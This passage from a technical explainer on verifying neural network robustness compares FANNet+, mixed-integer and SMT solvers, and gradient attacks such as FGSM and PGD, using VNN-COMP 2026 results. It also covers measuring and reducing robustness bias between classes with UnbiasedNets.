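### FANNet+

FANNet's model has an initial state plus one state for each combination of noise vector and label the network might return. With n noise vectors and C labels, that makes 1 + nC states. The heart disease network has four continuous inputs. Noise of up to ±10% on these inputs gives 21⁴, or 194,481, noise vectors, and therefore 388,963 states.

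FANNet+, the improved version from 2023, stores the noise as a symbol instead of listing its values, so all states with the same label merge into one. The property depends only on whether the label is right, so three states are enough: an initial state, one for a correct answer and one for a wrong answer. The property now includes the noise limit: "either the output is always correct, or the noise exceeds the limit". This property is harder to check, but the smaller model makes checking easier overall.

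For the heart disease network at ±10%, the average proof time fell from about 87,800 seconds, or just over a day, to about 15 seconds. For the leukaemia network at the largest range tested, it fell from about 2.4 hours to less than a second. Naseer and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 8,000 times. Both versions gave the same tolerance for each network.

The faster search also corrected an earlier finding. With more time to collect counterexamples, FANNet+ found some with positive noise on the fifth gene, so the 2023 paper calls this input only "relatively insensitive". The original collection was never meant to be exhaustive, and a checker returns whichever counterexample it reaches first, so the absence of one kind of counterexample from the list doesn't prove that none exists. To test the claim properly, an analyst would restrict the fifth input to positive noise and use nuXmv to try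 to prove that the label never changes.

The second improvement, input segmentation, is for properties that cover a wide range of inputs instead of the noise around a single one. FANNet+ divides the range of each input into segments. It lets one input vary over its whole range while it fixes the others at random values, one from each chosen segment, and then works through the combinations. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. The procedure skips the other values that the fixed inputs could take, so it can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists.

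Naseer and colleagues tried FANNet+ on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs and 13,305 parameters, compared with 141 parameters for the leukaemia network and 622 for the heart disease network. For one safety property, FANNet+ found violations in 34 of the networks within two hours each. Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, found violations in the same 34 and in six more.

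The paper also reports a violation of another property in a network that Reluplex and its successor Marabou had both declared safe. However, the counterexample as printed doesn't contradict the solvers' results, because its second input is 3 and the property covers only values from −0.06 to 0.06 for that input.

### Splitting on neurons instead of listing noise

Exact solvers such as Reluplex search a range of noise values without trying each one. A ReLU neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the solver can find its lowest score over the range.

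The one-input network that defeated FGSM has a single ReLU, so there are only two cases:

s(x) = 1 + 0.2x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1

- **Neuron off (x ≤ 0.5).** The score is 1 + 0.2x. It is lowest at x = −1, where it equals 0.8, so there is no counterexample in this part of the range.
- **Neuron on (x ≥ 0.5).** The score is 1 + 0.2x − 3x + 1.5 = 2.5 − 2.8x. It reaches zero at x = 2.5/2.8, or about 0.893, and is negative from there up to x = 1.

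These two calculations cover every real number in the range, including the fractions that a whole-number search skips. They give the exact tolerance, 0.893, and the complete set of counterexamples, which is every x above 0.893 and up to 1.

A network with k neurons has 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, but many can't occur. For the 20 hidden neurons of the leukaemia network, 2ᵏ is 1,048,576. Each neuron switches along a flat surface in the five-dimensional space of inputs, and 20 such surfaces divide that space into at most 21,700 regions, each with a single on/off combination. An exact solver would therefore need at most 21,700 linear calculations per sample, far fewer than the 6,436,343 noise vectors in the whole-number search. Its proof would also cover noise at fractional percentages.

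### How solvers avoid most of the cases

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the two states of a neuron as a set of inequalities. Let z be the neuron's input, y its output, and l and u the lowest and highest values that z can take. A variable a records whether the neuron is on (1) or off (0):

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a = 0 or 1

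If a is 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The solver adds the limits on the perturbation and the condition that some wrong label scores higher than the correct one, then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds some, they contain a counterexample, and if it proves that there are none, the network is robust at that input. The method is called mixed-integer programming because a must be a whole number and the other variables need not be.

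Many neurons don't need the variable a. With a budget of 0.4 in the one-input example, x stays below 0.5, so the neuron is always off and the network is linear. Tjeng and colleagues look for such "stable" neurons with a quick method, interval arithmetic, which adds up the lowest and highest possible contributions to each neuron. They use slower linear programming only for neurons that are still undecided.

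For unstable neurons, the solver can first try a faster approximation, called a relaxation, in which the variable a may take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxation allows every output the real neuron could produce and some that it couldn't. If even the lowest relaxed score is positive, the network is robust and the solver doesn't need to do any splitting. With a budget of 0.8, the neuron in the example can be on or off, but the relaxed score never falls below 0.26, so a single linear calculation proves robustness.

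The relaxation can also produce false alarms. With a budget of 1, it allows the neuron an output of up to 0.25 at x = 0, where the real output is 0. In a larger network, these errors add up, and the relaxed score may be negative even though no counterexample exists. The solver then picks an unstable neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate problems, and computes new limits for each. This process, called branch and bound, continues until every branch has a positive lower limit or one of them yields a real counterexample.

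Computing the neurons' limits over only the box around each image, instead of over all possible images, can make the solver much faster. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, with a maximum perturbation of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues reduced the average time from 58 seconds to 3.5 seconds this way. The solver explored fewer than two branches per image on average, and none for at least half the images.

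Reluplex and Marabou also split on neurons but use SMT solving (satisfiability modulo theories), which combines a logical search over on-off choices with a solver for linear arithmetic. Some SMT-based tools also record which combinations are impossible. For example, after finding that three neurons can't all be on together, the solver skips every later combination that contains all three. The model checker nuXmv also uses SMT solving, so the gap between FANNet and the specialised solvers comes largely from how they describe the network and from techniques designed for ReLUs.

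### Collecting more than one counterexample

Excluding vectors one at a time works for FANNet only because its whole-number noise allows a finite number of vectors. With real-valued noise, the next counterexample can be almost identical to the last. In the one-input network, a solver barred from returning x = 1 could return 0.9999, then 0.9998, and so on.

An analyst who wants different counterexamples can exclude a small box around each one, or exclude the combination of on and off neurons that produced it. Excluding a combination removes a whole linear region, and the number of regions is finite. The analyst can also ask for one counterexample per wrong label to learn which mistakes are possible within the budget. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of counterexamples for some networks.

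A solver's search order affects which counterexamples it returns, so it partly determines the proportion of each kind in a collection. This is a reason for caution with any bias score based on the number of counterexamples rather than the number of inputs that have at least one.

### How hard the problem is

Naseer and colleagues note that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore easy to check, but a method that always finds one quickly could also be used to solve a large class of difficult problems quickly. One of them is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃".

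3-SAT is easy to write as a network. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 when the condition above fails and 0 when it holds. The sum of one such neuron per condition is 0 exactly when every condition holds. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 could also make the sum 0 without representing true or false, but ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is positive for every such x, so a second output can detect them. Finding an input for which both outputs are 0 therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

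*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all of them, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still have many manageable instances.

NP-completeness also doesn't prove that a solver needs exponential time. Verifying a network can still be hard when it has few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even for networks with a single input, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

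### What solvers could handle in 2026

The competition gives each tool a network, a range of inputs and a time limit, often a minute or two. All tools run on rented machines of equal cost, most with one graphics processor. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines branch and bound with a fast way of calculating linear bounds on a graphics processor.

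In second place, with 3,108 problems settled, was Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

| Networks | Parameters | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Fully connected image classifiers (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 152 of 180 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
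| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the 116-second limit for each one. In the original work on these networks, some problems took days.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its number of parameters than on how many neurons can switch within the perturbation budget, how the network was trained and which operations it uses. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, although some of those properties let only one pixel change. No tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic sign classifiers, and all 36 answers were counterexamples.

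The percentages also depend on how the organisers chose the problems. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images for which a basic method could already prove robustness, so 160 of 200 understates what a solver would achieve on ordinary test images.

In a larger experiment, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on the complete 10,000-image test set for each of six networks trained for provable robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, but the rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across networks. The highest rate was for a wide CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 2/255. Its narrower version timed out on 6.6% of images.

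Transformers remain difficult to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have at most three layers and about 76,000 parameters. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of 200 images, while another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200.

### Checking a solver's answer

ACT's result is hard to assess because a claimed proof is much harder to check than a counterexample. Before the competition, the benchmark's designers removed most images for which PGD could find a counterexample, so if some of ACT's 200 proofs were wrong, there might be no known counterexample to show it. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported.

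Even the best tools can make mistakes. One benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers made hard for PGD to find, and α,β-CROWN received a penalty on one of the benchmark's 60 problems. For an important result, an analyst can run a second solver with a different design, or test the solver on networks with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is to have proofs that a separate program can check.

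Counterexamples also need checking because of rounding. A solver may treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the software that runs the network rounds every result. That software can then correctly classify a counterexample that lies very close to the boundary between two classes. The organisers therefore run every submitted input through the network in one fixed version of a standard program. The input must lie within the allowed range, with no tolerance. If the outputs miss the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

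When building a collection, an analyst can run each solver result through the deployed network and save only those that are within the perturbation budget and still get the wrong label.

In VNN-LIB, the competition's standard format, the user describes a counterexample to robustness, for instance "every pixel is within ε of the original, and some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one". The answer "sat" means that the solver found such an input, so the network fails the robustness requirement, and "unsat" means that it proved there is none, so the network meets the requirement.

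## Comparing FGSM with exact search: coverage, distance, cost and how to choose

FGSM tests one perturbation of an input, while an exact solver determines whether any perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification. The solver can take thousands of times as long, so an analyst usually runs gradient attacks on every input and must decide when a proof is worth the extra time.

### Setting up a fair comparison

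A comparison only makes sense if both methods start from the same inputs and search the same set of perturbations. The inputs should be correctly classified and drawn in the same way. Verification benchmarks often fail this condition because their designers select problems for difficulty. For example, Ladner and colleagues report that the designers of the CIFAR-100 problems in the 2026 verification competition deliberately kept about 18% with known counterexamples, so that percentage doesn't measure how vulnerable the networks are.

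The budget and the type of noise also have to match. Suppose a patient has gene measurements of 2,000 and 50. Noise of ±10% allows changes of 200 and 5. An absolute budget of 5 would allow only a 0.25% change in the first measurement, while a budget of 200 would allow a 400% change in the second. In *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, Naseer (2024) objects that most analyses apply norm-based noise to normalised inputs, while real noise affects the raw measurements.

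To compare FGSM with FANNet, the model-checking method used on the leukaemia network, an analyst can run the proportional version of FGSM at whole percentages. At 8%, each gene moves by +8%, −8% or not at all, so the perturbation is one of the noise vectors the model checker covered. If FGSM changed a correct answer at 8%, either the proof of ±11% tolerance or the FGSM code would be wrong. A changed answer at 10.5% wouldn't contradict the proof, which covers only whole percentages.

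FGSM code usually clips pixels to the valid range, while a solver enforces only the limits that the user writes into the problem. Without those limits, it may return a pixel with a brightness of −0.05. A solver also normally lets brightness take any real value, so it may find a counterexample that no 8-bit image file can store. If the attack rounds its images, the analyst should round the solver's results too and classify them again.

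### What it means to find nothing

If an attack fails or a solver runs out of time, a counterexample may still exist. To measure how often PGD, a stronger attack than FGSM, misses counterexamples, Tjeng and colleagues ran it and their exact solver on the 10,000 MNIST test images. For the five networks below, the solver found either a counterexample or a proof that none exists for every image. The convolutional networks were trained to keep a provable limit on the worst-case loss low, and the fully connected one was trained on PGD perturbations.

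| Network | ε | Error, unaltered | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable inputs PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 88% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

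The last column leaves out images that the network misclassified without any perturbation. In the first row, the exact error is 2.49 percentage points above the unaltered error, and PGD found 2.22 of those points, or 89%. Comparing the two error rates directly would give 94%, because the original mistakes would count as successes for both methods.

These figures show that a failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness in some settings than in others. On the convolutional network at ε = 0.1, only about 1 in 355 of the images that withstood PGD had a counterexample. At ε = 0.4, about 1 in 6 did. An analyst who sees only the PGD results can't tell how many of the surviving images have counterexamples.

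The table doesn't include FGSM, which takes only a single step and would probably have missed more. On the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the difference between the two attacks' success rates implies that at least 1 in 15 of the images on which FGSM failed had a counterexample.

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by noise tolerance and found that PGD with one random start nearly always succeeded when the tolerance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the tolerance approached ε. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that most of its counterexamples lie at distances just under ε, which would make the network look robust under PGD when it isn't.

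### How close the counterexamples are

Before clipping, an FGSM perturbation has an L∞ norm of exactly ε unless the gradient is zero everywhere. A solver that only has to find some counterexample within ε may also return one at distance ε. To get the closest one, the user has to either ask the solver to minimise the distance or run a binary search over ε.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used such a search to test how close the Carlini-Wagner attack comes to the minimum. They trained a fully connected MNIST network with three layers of 24 neurons, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. For each of ten test images, they looked for the smallest change that would produce each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 runs for each combination of network and distance measure.

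Each run began with a perturbation from the Carlini-Wagner attack. The exact solver Reluplex then checked whether a smaller one existed, and the binary search repeated this check until it had located the minimum to within 0.001. Starting from an attack result requires fewer queries, because narrowing a range of width 0.063 down to 0.001 takes about six, compared with ten for a range of width 1.

| Network and norm | Runs that finished | Carlini-Wagner distance | Minimum distance | Average reduction |
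|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| PGD-trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The L1 norm adds up the changes to all the pixels. Carlini and colleagues disregard the L1 result for the ordinary network because only six runs finished.

On average, the attack came fairly close to the minimum distance, but in many cases the closest counterexample was 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack had found, because the attack had stopped in a local minimum. When the researchers moved the image slightly towards the true closest counterexample, gradient descent then found it, whereas random moves hardly helped. The attack also tended to fail on the same image for several target digits. For an image of a 9 on the PGD-trained network, exact search found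 counterexamples 21% to 47% closer than the attack's.

Reluplex mostly finished the runs with nearby counterexamples, so the finished runs aren't a random sample. Across all 90 L∞ runs on the ordinary network, the mean Carlini-Wagner distance was 0.063, so it must have been about 0.078 for the 52 that timed out. The attack's accuracy on those 52 is unknown.

Carlini and colleagues say that iterative attacks do substantially better than single-step methods such as FGSM, which they find unsurprising because Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM to demonstrate linearity rather than to find the closest counterexamples. But they give no FGSM distances, so we can't tell from their experiment how large the difference is. An analyst can measure it on a small network by dividing the first ε at which FGSM succeeds by the solver's tolerance. For a two-class linear classifier, this ratio is 1, apart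 from error due to the spacing of the budgets. For the one-input network on which FGSM failed earlier, it was 5.6.

The same experiment also tested a defence, PGD training. On the 35 L∞ runs that finished for both networks, it raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, or 4.2 times. Because these are exact minima, no future attack can find a closer counterexample for those images and target digits. In 7 of the 35 runs, however, the closest counterexample was nearer on the PGD-trained network, by 12.8% on average, so an average improvement can hide inputs that became more vulnerable.

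### Number and variety

An FGSM sweep searches only one line from each input, while a solver can return counterexamples anywhere in the box. On larger networks, the solver's repeated queries take a lot of computation. A gradient attack can produce a different candidate with one more gradient calculation by starting from a random point or targeting another class. Random starts and targeted attacks are therefore usually better than a solver for building a large, varied collection. A solver is more useful for showing that a list is complete or that a certain kind of mistake can't occur within the box.

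### Running time

Tjeng and colleagues' solver took 3.5 seconds per image on the first network in their table, using eight processor cores, and about ten hours for the full test set. In Rashedi and Schupp's tests on two small networks, FGSM processed 9,000 inputs in under two seconds. The difference in time per input is roughly four orders of magnitude, though the networks and hardware were different.

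A solver's running time is hard to predict from the architecture. Another convolutional network had the same layers as the one that took 3.5 seconds, but was trained on PGD perturbations. The solver took 136 seconds per image on this network, which would add up to almost 16 days for the full test set. On average, 546 of the network's 4,804 ReLUs could switch within the budget, compared with 121 for the faster network. The solver could also rule out fewer wrong labels in advance, about three per image instead of six or seven.

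The optimisation software also matters. Tjeng and colleagues tried three programs on the 3.5-second network, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Gurobi, a commercial program, settled every image. Cbc, which is free, took 19 seconds on average and placed the error between 4.30% and 4.82%. GLPK, also free, took 36 seconds and placed it between 3.50% and 7.30%. With GLPK, the time-limited exact search found fewer counterexamples than PGD, which had reached 4.11%.

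For a network with few inputs and whole-number noise, such as the leukaemia network, the analyst can test every case, but the number of cases rises steeply with the range. At ±40%, the five genes have 81⁵, or about 3.5 billion, noise vectors per patient, which is 542 times as many as at ±11%. FGSM would need one gradient and 40 classifications per patient to try every whole percentage up to 40, but it would cover only 40 of those vectors and couldn't prove a tolerance. FANNet+ covers the whole range without listing the vectors.

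### Size of network

FGSM works on any network for which you can compute one forward and one backward pass, so its main limit is memory. Exact methods are limited to much smaller networks, although that limit has risen quickly. Carlini and colleagues wrote that solvers could only handle networks with a few hundred neurons. Tjeng and colleagues then analysed a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs and reached the time limit on only 0.31% of the images. This is probably partly because the network misclassified 73% of the images without any perturbation, and such cases are quick to settle.

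Exact search works far less well on transformers than on other networks, as the 2026 competition showed. For a large language model, or even an ordinary-sized vision transformer, an analyst will probably have to rely on attacks such as FGSM instead.

### Combining the results into a range

A confirmed counterexample shows that an input is vulnerable, and a proof shows that it isn't. Together they put limits on the share of vulnerable inputs, even when some cases remain open:

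found / n ≤ vulnerable share ≤ (n − proved) / n

Here n is the number of correctly classified inputs tested. Suppose n is 1,000 and FGSM makes the network misclassify 300 of them. A stronger attack succeeds on another 60, and a solver proves 560 robust. The remaining 80 are undecided.

| After this step | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30% | 100% |
| Stronger attack | 36% | 100% |
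| Solver | 36% | 44% |

Better attacks can only raise the lower limit, and more proofs can only reduce the upper one. FGSM found 300 vulnerable inputs out of a total between 360 and 440, so its coverage was between 68% and 83%.

Of the 920 settled inputs, 39% were vulnerable, but we can't assume the same rate for the other 80, which are undecided because they were hard for both methods. The range describes only these 1,000 inputs. If they are a random sample, sampling error widens it to roughly 33% to 47% for new inputs of the same kind.

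Undecided cases can make it impossible to rank two networks. Ladner and colleagues list results for two CIFAR-10 networks trained for provable robustness, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. α,β-CROWN proved that the narrower network classified 66.0% of the test images correctly under every allowed perturbation, compared with 60.3% for the wider one. It timed out on some of the other images, so the true figure could be as high as 72.6% for the narrower network and 74.6% for the wider one. The narrower network has the better guarantee, but the wider one could still be more robust.

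### Why many verifiers run an attack first

If an input is vulnerable, a quick attack may find a counterexample before the solver starts splitting the problem into cases. In the example above, the attacks removed 360 inputs from the solver's list, which saves six hours at one minute per input.

Running FGSM first can also reduce the work for PGD, the stronger attack. PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts computes up to 2,000 gradients per input. FGSM takes 1,000 gradients for the whole set and removes 300 inputs, which saves PGD up to 600,000 gradients. In practice the saving is smaller, because PGD can stop at its first success and many of these inputs are easy to attack.

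Several tools in the 2026 competition work in this order. NNV tests a fixed number of sample points before it attempts a proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline, runs PGD and then a fast bounding method that never splits into cases. Agate instead runs an attack and a proof search in parallel. The α,β-CROWN team's description doesn't mention an attack step, but on several ACAS Xu aircraft problems the tool also returned counterexamples faster (0.3 to 0.5 seconds) than proofs (about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds).

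SuperSimple's results show how much of the work an attack can do. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. One set of sentence classifiers supplied 662 of the counterexamples for both tools, so the separate benchmarks are more informative:

| Problems | Counterexamples from SuperSimple | Most found by any one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 |
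| Fully connected image classifiers | 126 | 127 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 35 | 39 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 | 47 |
| Networks that encode 3-SAT problems | 34 | 50 |
| Counterexamples hidden from PGD | 0 | 45 |

On the image and sentence classifiers, PGD found nearly every known counterexample. It did much worse on the 3-SAT networks and found none of the counterexamples the designers had made hard for it to find. The comparison favours PGD somewhat, because the problems no tool solved may contain counterexamples missing from the last column.

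On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple matched the best tools on counterexamples but produced no proofs, while α,β-CROWN produced 127. So for ordinary classifiers, the main benefit of an advanced verifier is its proofs. An analyst who only wants counterexamples can usually stop after running a strong attack.

### When rounding changes the verdict

Different hardware may round the same calculation differently. Kaulen and colleagues saw this in the 2025 competition, when some counterexamples that had worked during a tool's search failed on the organisers' machines. They therefore scored the competition twice, once accepting only counterexamples that violated the property exactly and once allowing an error of up to 0.000001.

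This tiny allowance changed many verdicts. Incorrect results rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV and from 0 to 2 for PyRAT. Accepted proofs fell by the same amounts, 51 in total. For SobolBox, whose "robust" answers come from sampling and aren't true proofs, incorrect results rose from 55 to 437. NNV and another tool, nnenum, swapped places in the ranking.

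The 51 rejected proofs may have been correct. With a tolerance, a point that narrowly fails to violate the property counts as a counterexample, so a correct proof of the original property can appear wrong. The stricter 2026 rules on checking counterexamples were a response to this problem.

The 2026 totals are a poor measure of rounding error because they combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate has 955 "incorrect" results, many caused by a late bug that damaged its counterexample files. NeuralSAT has 94, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers, but the published totals don't include the causes.

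Rounding is a bigger problem for exact searches than for FGSM, because the closest counterexample lies on the boundary between two classes, while an FGSM perturbation often goes well past that boundary. When saving solver results, an analyst can require the wrong class to lead by a small margin, such as 0.001. This makes the recorded distance slightly larger but the counterexample easier to reproduce.

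### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what the result is for. To show that a network isn't robust, the analyst should run FGSM, then PGD or AutoAttack, and stop at the first confirmed counterexample. A solver is worth trying only if those attacks fail and the network is small enough. Gradient attacks are better for building a large collection for training or for testing a detector, even on small networks, because that work requires many perturbations and no proofs.

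To claim that a network is robust, the analyst needs a method that covers the whole box:

| Network | Method when a guarantee is necessary | Method when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class linear model | Calculate the tolerance directly | The same calculation |
| Few inputs, each with a small number of possible values | Test every combination, or use a model checker | FGSM, then PGD |
| ReLU network with up to a few million parameters | Attack first, then run a complete solver on the inputs that survive | FGSM, then PGD or AutoAttack |
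| Larger network, transformer or network with binary weights | Try a solver on a sample, and expect many timeouts | AutoAttack or another strong attack |

The parameter counts are only a guide, since two networks with identical layers can differ almost fortyfold in solving time. Before a full run, the analyst can try the solver on 100 inputs chosen at random from those that withstood the attacks, with a fixed time limit for each. If five remain undecided, a full run will probably give a narrow range. If 60 do, a longer time limit may not be enough, and a guarantee may be practical only for a smaller perturbation budget.

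An owner who can still change the network can also speed up exact search by setting small weights to zero. Tjeng and colleagues did this to a network on which 16% of the images had timed out, zeroing the smallest 80% of weights in the first layer and 25% in the second. Error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while timeouts fell to 3% and the average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds. The highest possible error under attack dropped from 30.8% to 18.3%. The proofs apply only to the modified network, so the owner has to deploy that version.

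If the concern is random sensor noise rather than an attacker, the worst case may matter less than how often errors occur. Sampling can estimate the error rate for a network of any size. If 3,000 independent random noise vectors cause no error on an input, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such vectors do. Naseer recommends giving a confidence interval like this whenever an exact result cannot be obtained. The interval depends on the assumed noise distribution and does not cover deliberately chosen perturbations.

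## Measuring which classes are easiest to flip

A network can be much easier to fool on some classes than on others, even if it is equally accurate on all of them on unperturbed inputs. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) named this difference robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness*. An analyst can measure it by counting how many inputs of each class have a counterexample. The count also depends on the perturbation budget and the search method, so a difference between classes needs checking before anyone blames the training data.

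### Turning counts into a score

UnbiasedNets, which Mahum Naseer and colleagues published in 2023, measures robustness bias and then tries to reduce it by changing the training data. It accepts counterexamples from either a model checker or FGSM. For each class i, Naseer divides the number of inputs that the network misclassifies under noise by the number it still classifies correctly:

Rᵢ = misclassified inputs of class i / correctly classified inputs of class i

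The bias score, B_R, is the largest difference between one class's ratio and the mean of the others, ignoring the sign:

B_R = max over i of |Rᵢ − mean of Rⱼ over all j ≠ i|

Suppose a network correctly classifies 100 unaltered inputs from each of three classes, and an attack flips 20, 30 and 50 of them.

| Class | Flipped | Still correct | R | Mean R of the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
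| A | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

B_R is therefore 0.66. A score of 0 would mean all classes have the same ratio. The score alone doesn't show which class is weak, so a report should list the R values too. With two classes, B_R is the difference between the two ratios.

The records from an FGSM sweep already contain the counts needed to compute R, the ratio of flipped to unflipped inputs. At a given ε, R for class c is flipped[c] / (tested[c] − flipped[c]).

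B_R does not account for the number of inputs. Flipping 2, 3 and 5 inputs out of 10 per class gives the same 0.66 as flipping 20, 30 and 50 out of 100. Three equally vulnerable classes could easily produce the smaller counts by chance, but they would be very unlikely to produce the larger ones.

### Using the counts to change the training data

A common remedy for bias is to train on equal numbers of inputs from each class. Naseer argues that equal numbers aren't enough, because one class may be spread over a much larger region of possible inputs than another. UnbiasedNets instead aims for equal density, meaning the same number of training inputs per unit of volume in each class's region. It works as follows:

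1. For each class, find the lowest and highest value of every feature in the training data, and widen this range by the network's noise tolerance.
2. Where the ranges of two classes partly overlap, remove the overlap. If a feature runs from 2 to 8 in one class and from 7 to 10 in the other, the new ranges are 2 to 7 and 8 to 10.
3. Narrow the ranges of the most tightly clustered features further, to keep out unusual values.
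4. Draw random values from these ranges to create synthetic inputs for each class.
5. Group similar inputs within each class and keep one from each group.
6. Compare the correlations between features with those in the original data. If they differ too much, generate new inputs.

The counterexamples determine how many inputs each class receives in step 4. UnbiasedNets divides each class's percentage of misclassified inputs by the lowest such percentage. In the example above, the percentages are 20, 30 and 50, so the ratios are 1, 1.5 and 2.5. If class A receives 40 synthetic inputs, class B receives 60 and class C receives 100. The rule fails if a class has no flipped inputs, because the lowest percentage is then zero. The analyst would have to raise the budget or set a minimum percentage.

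Removing the overlap in step 2 makes the synthetic labels more reliable, but the method then adds no data in the range the two classes share, where extra data may help the network most.

### Results on leukaemia and Iris

Naseer and colleagues had suspected that the leukaemia network was weaker on AML than on ALL because its training data had 27 ALL patients and 11 AML patients. UnbiasedNets tests whether changing the data helps. It also covers Iris, a set of flower measurements from three species. Iris has 120 flowers for training and 30 for testing, both divided equally between the species.

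The researchers used a model checker with noise of 1% to 40% of each feature's value and a limit of five minutes per input. They compared UnbiasedNets with four established ways of equalising class sizes. Random undersampling deletes inputs from the larger class, and random oversampling duplicates inputs from the smaller one. SMOTE and ADASYN create new inputs close to existing ones in the smaller class. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each method, and the table gives the mean B_R and its standard deviation.

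| Training data | Leukaemia | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| UnbiasedNets | 0.1236 ± 0.05 | 0.4906 ± 0.15 |
| SMOTE | 0.1452 ± 0.08 | 0.7709 ± 0.72 |
| Random undersampling | 0.1710 ± 0.07 | 0.5042 ± 0.11 |
| Random oversampling | 0.2213 ± 0.07 | 0.8059 ± 0.36 |
| Original | 0.2228 | 0.4732 |
| ADASYN | 0.2434 ± 0.06 | Not suitable |

On leukaemia, UnbiasedNets reduced the score by 45%, and SMOTE reduced it almost as much. The difference of 0.022 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.03, so ten runs don't show that UnbiasedNets is better. The original network's score has no standard deviation, so it is hard to know how much retraining alone would have changed the score.

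The score rose slightly on Iris, but the change is far too small to be meaningful. The test set has only ten flowers per species, so going from three flipped flowers to four raises R from 0.43 to 0.67. The Iris result does support the argument about equal numbers, since the original network had a fairly high score even though the classes were the same size.

The comparison with the other methods on Iris is less fair. Those methods need classes of unequal size, so the researchers first selected a random half of the data to create an imbalance. Naseer acknowledges that losing data this way may partly explain the poor scores for random oversampling and SMOTE.

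The researchers also tested the two main parts of UnbiasedNets separately on the leukaemia data, and each reduced the bias more than the full method did. Deleting similar ALL inputs reduced it most, and adding synthetic AML inputs did slightly better than the full method. They still prefer the combination because deletion leaves the network with less training data, and synthetic inputs alone may add little variety.

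### When the weaker class changes with the noise

Naseer and Shafique (2023) tested the effect of equal class sizes directly in *Link between Bias, Node Sensitivity and Long-Tail Distribution in trained DNNs*. They trained ten networks on the full leukaemia data and ten on a version in which they had randomly deleted patients with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) until the classes were the same size. They then used Storm, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how likely each network was to answer correctly under noise of up to ±20%.

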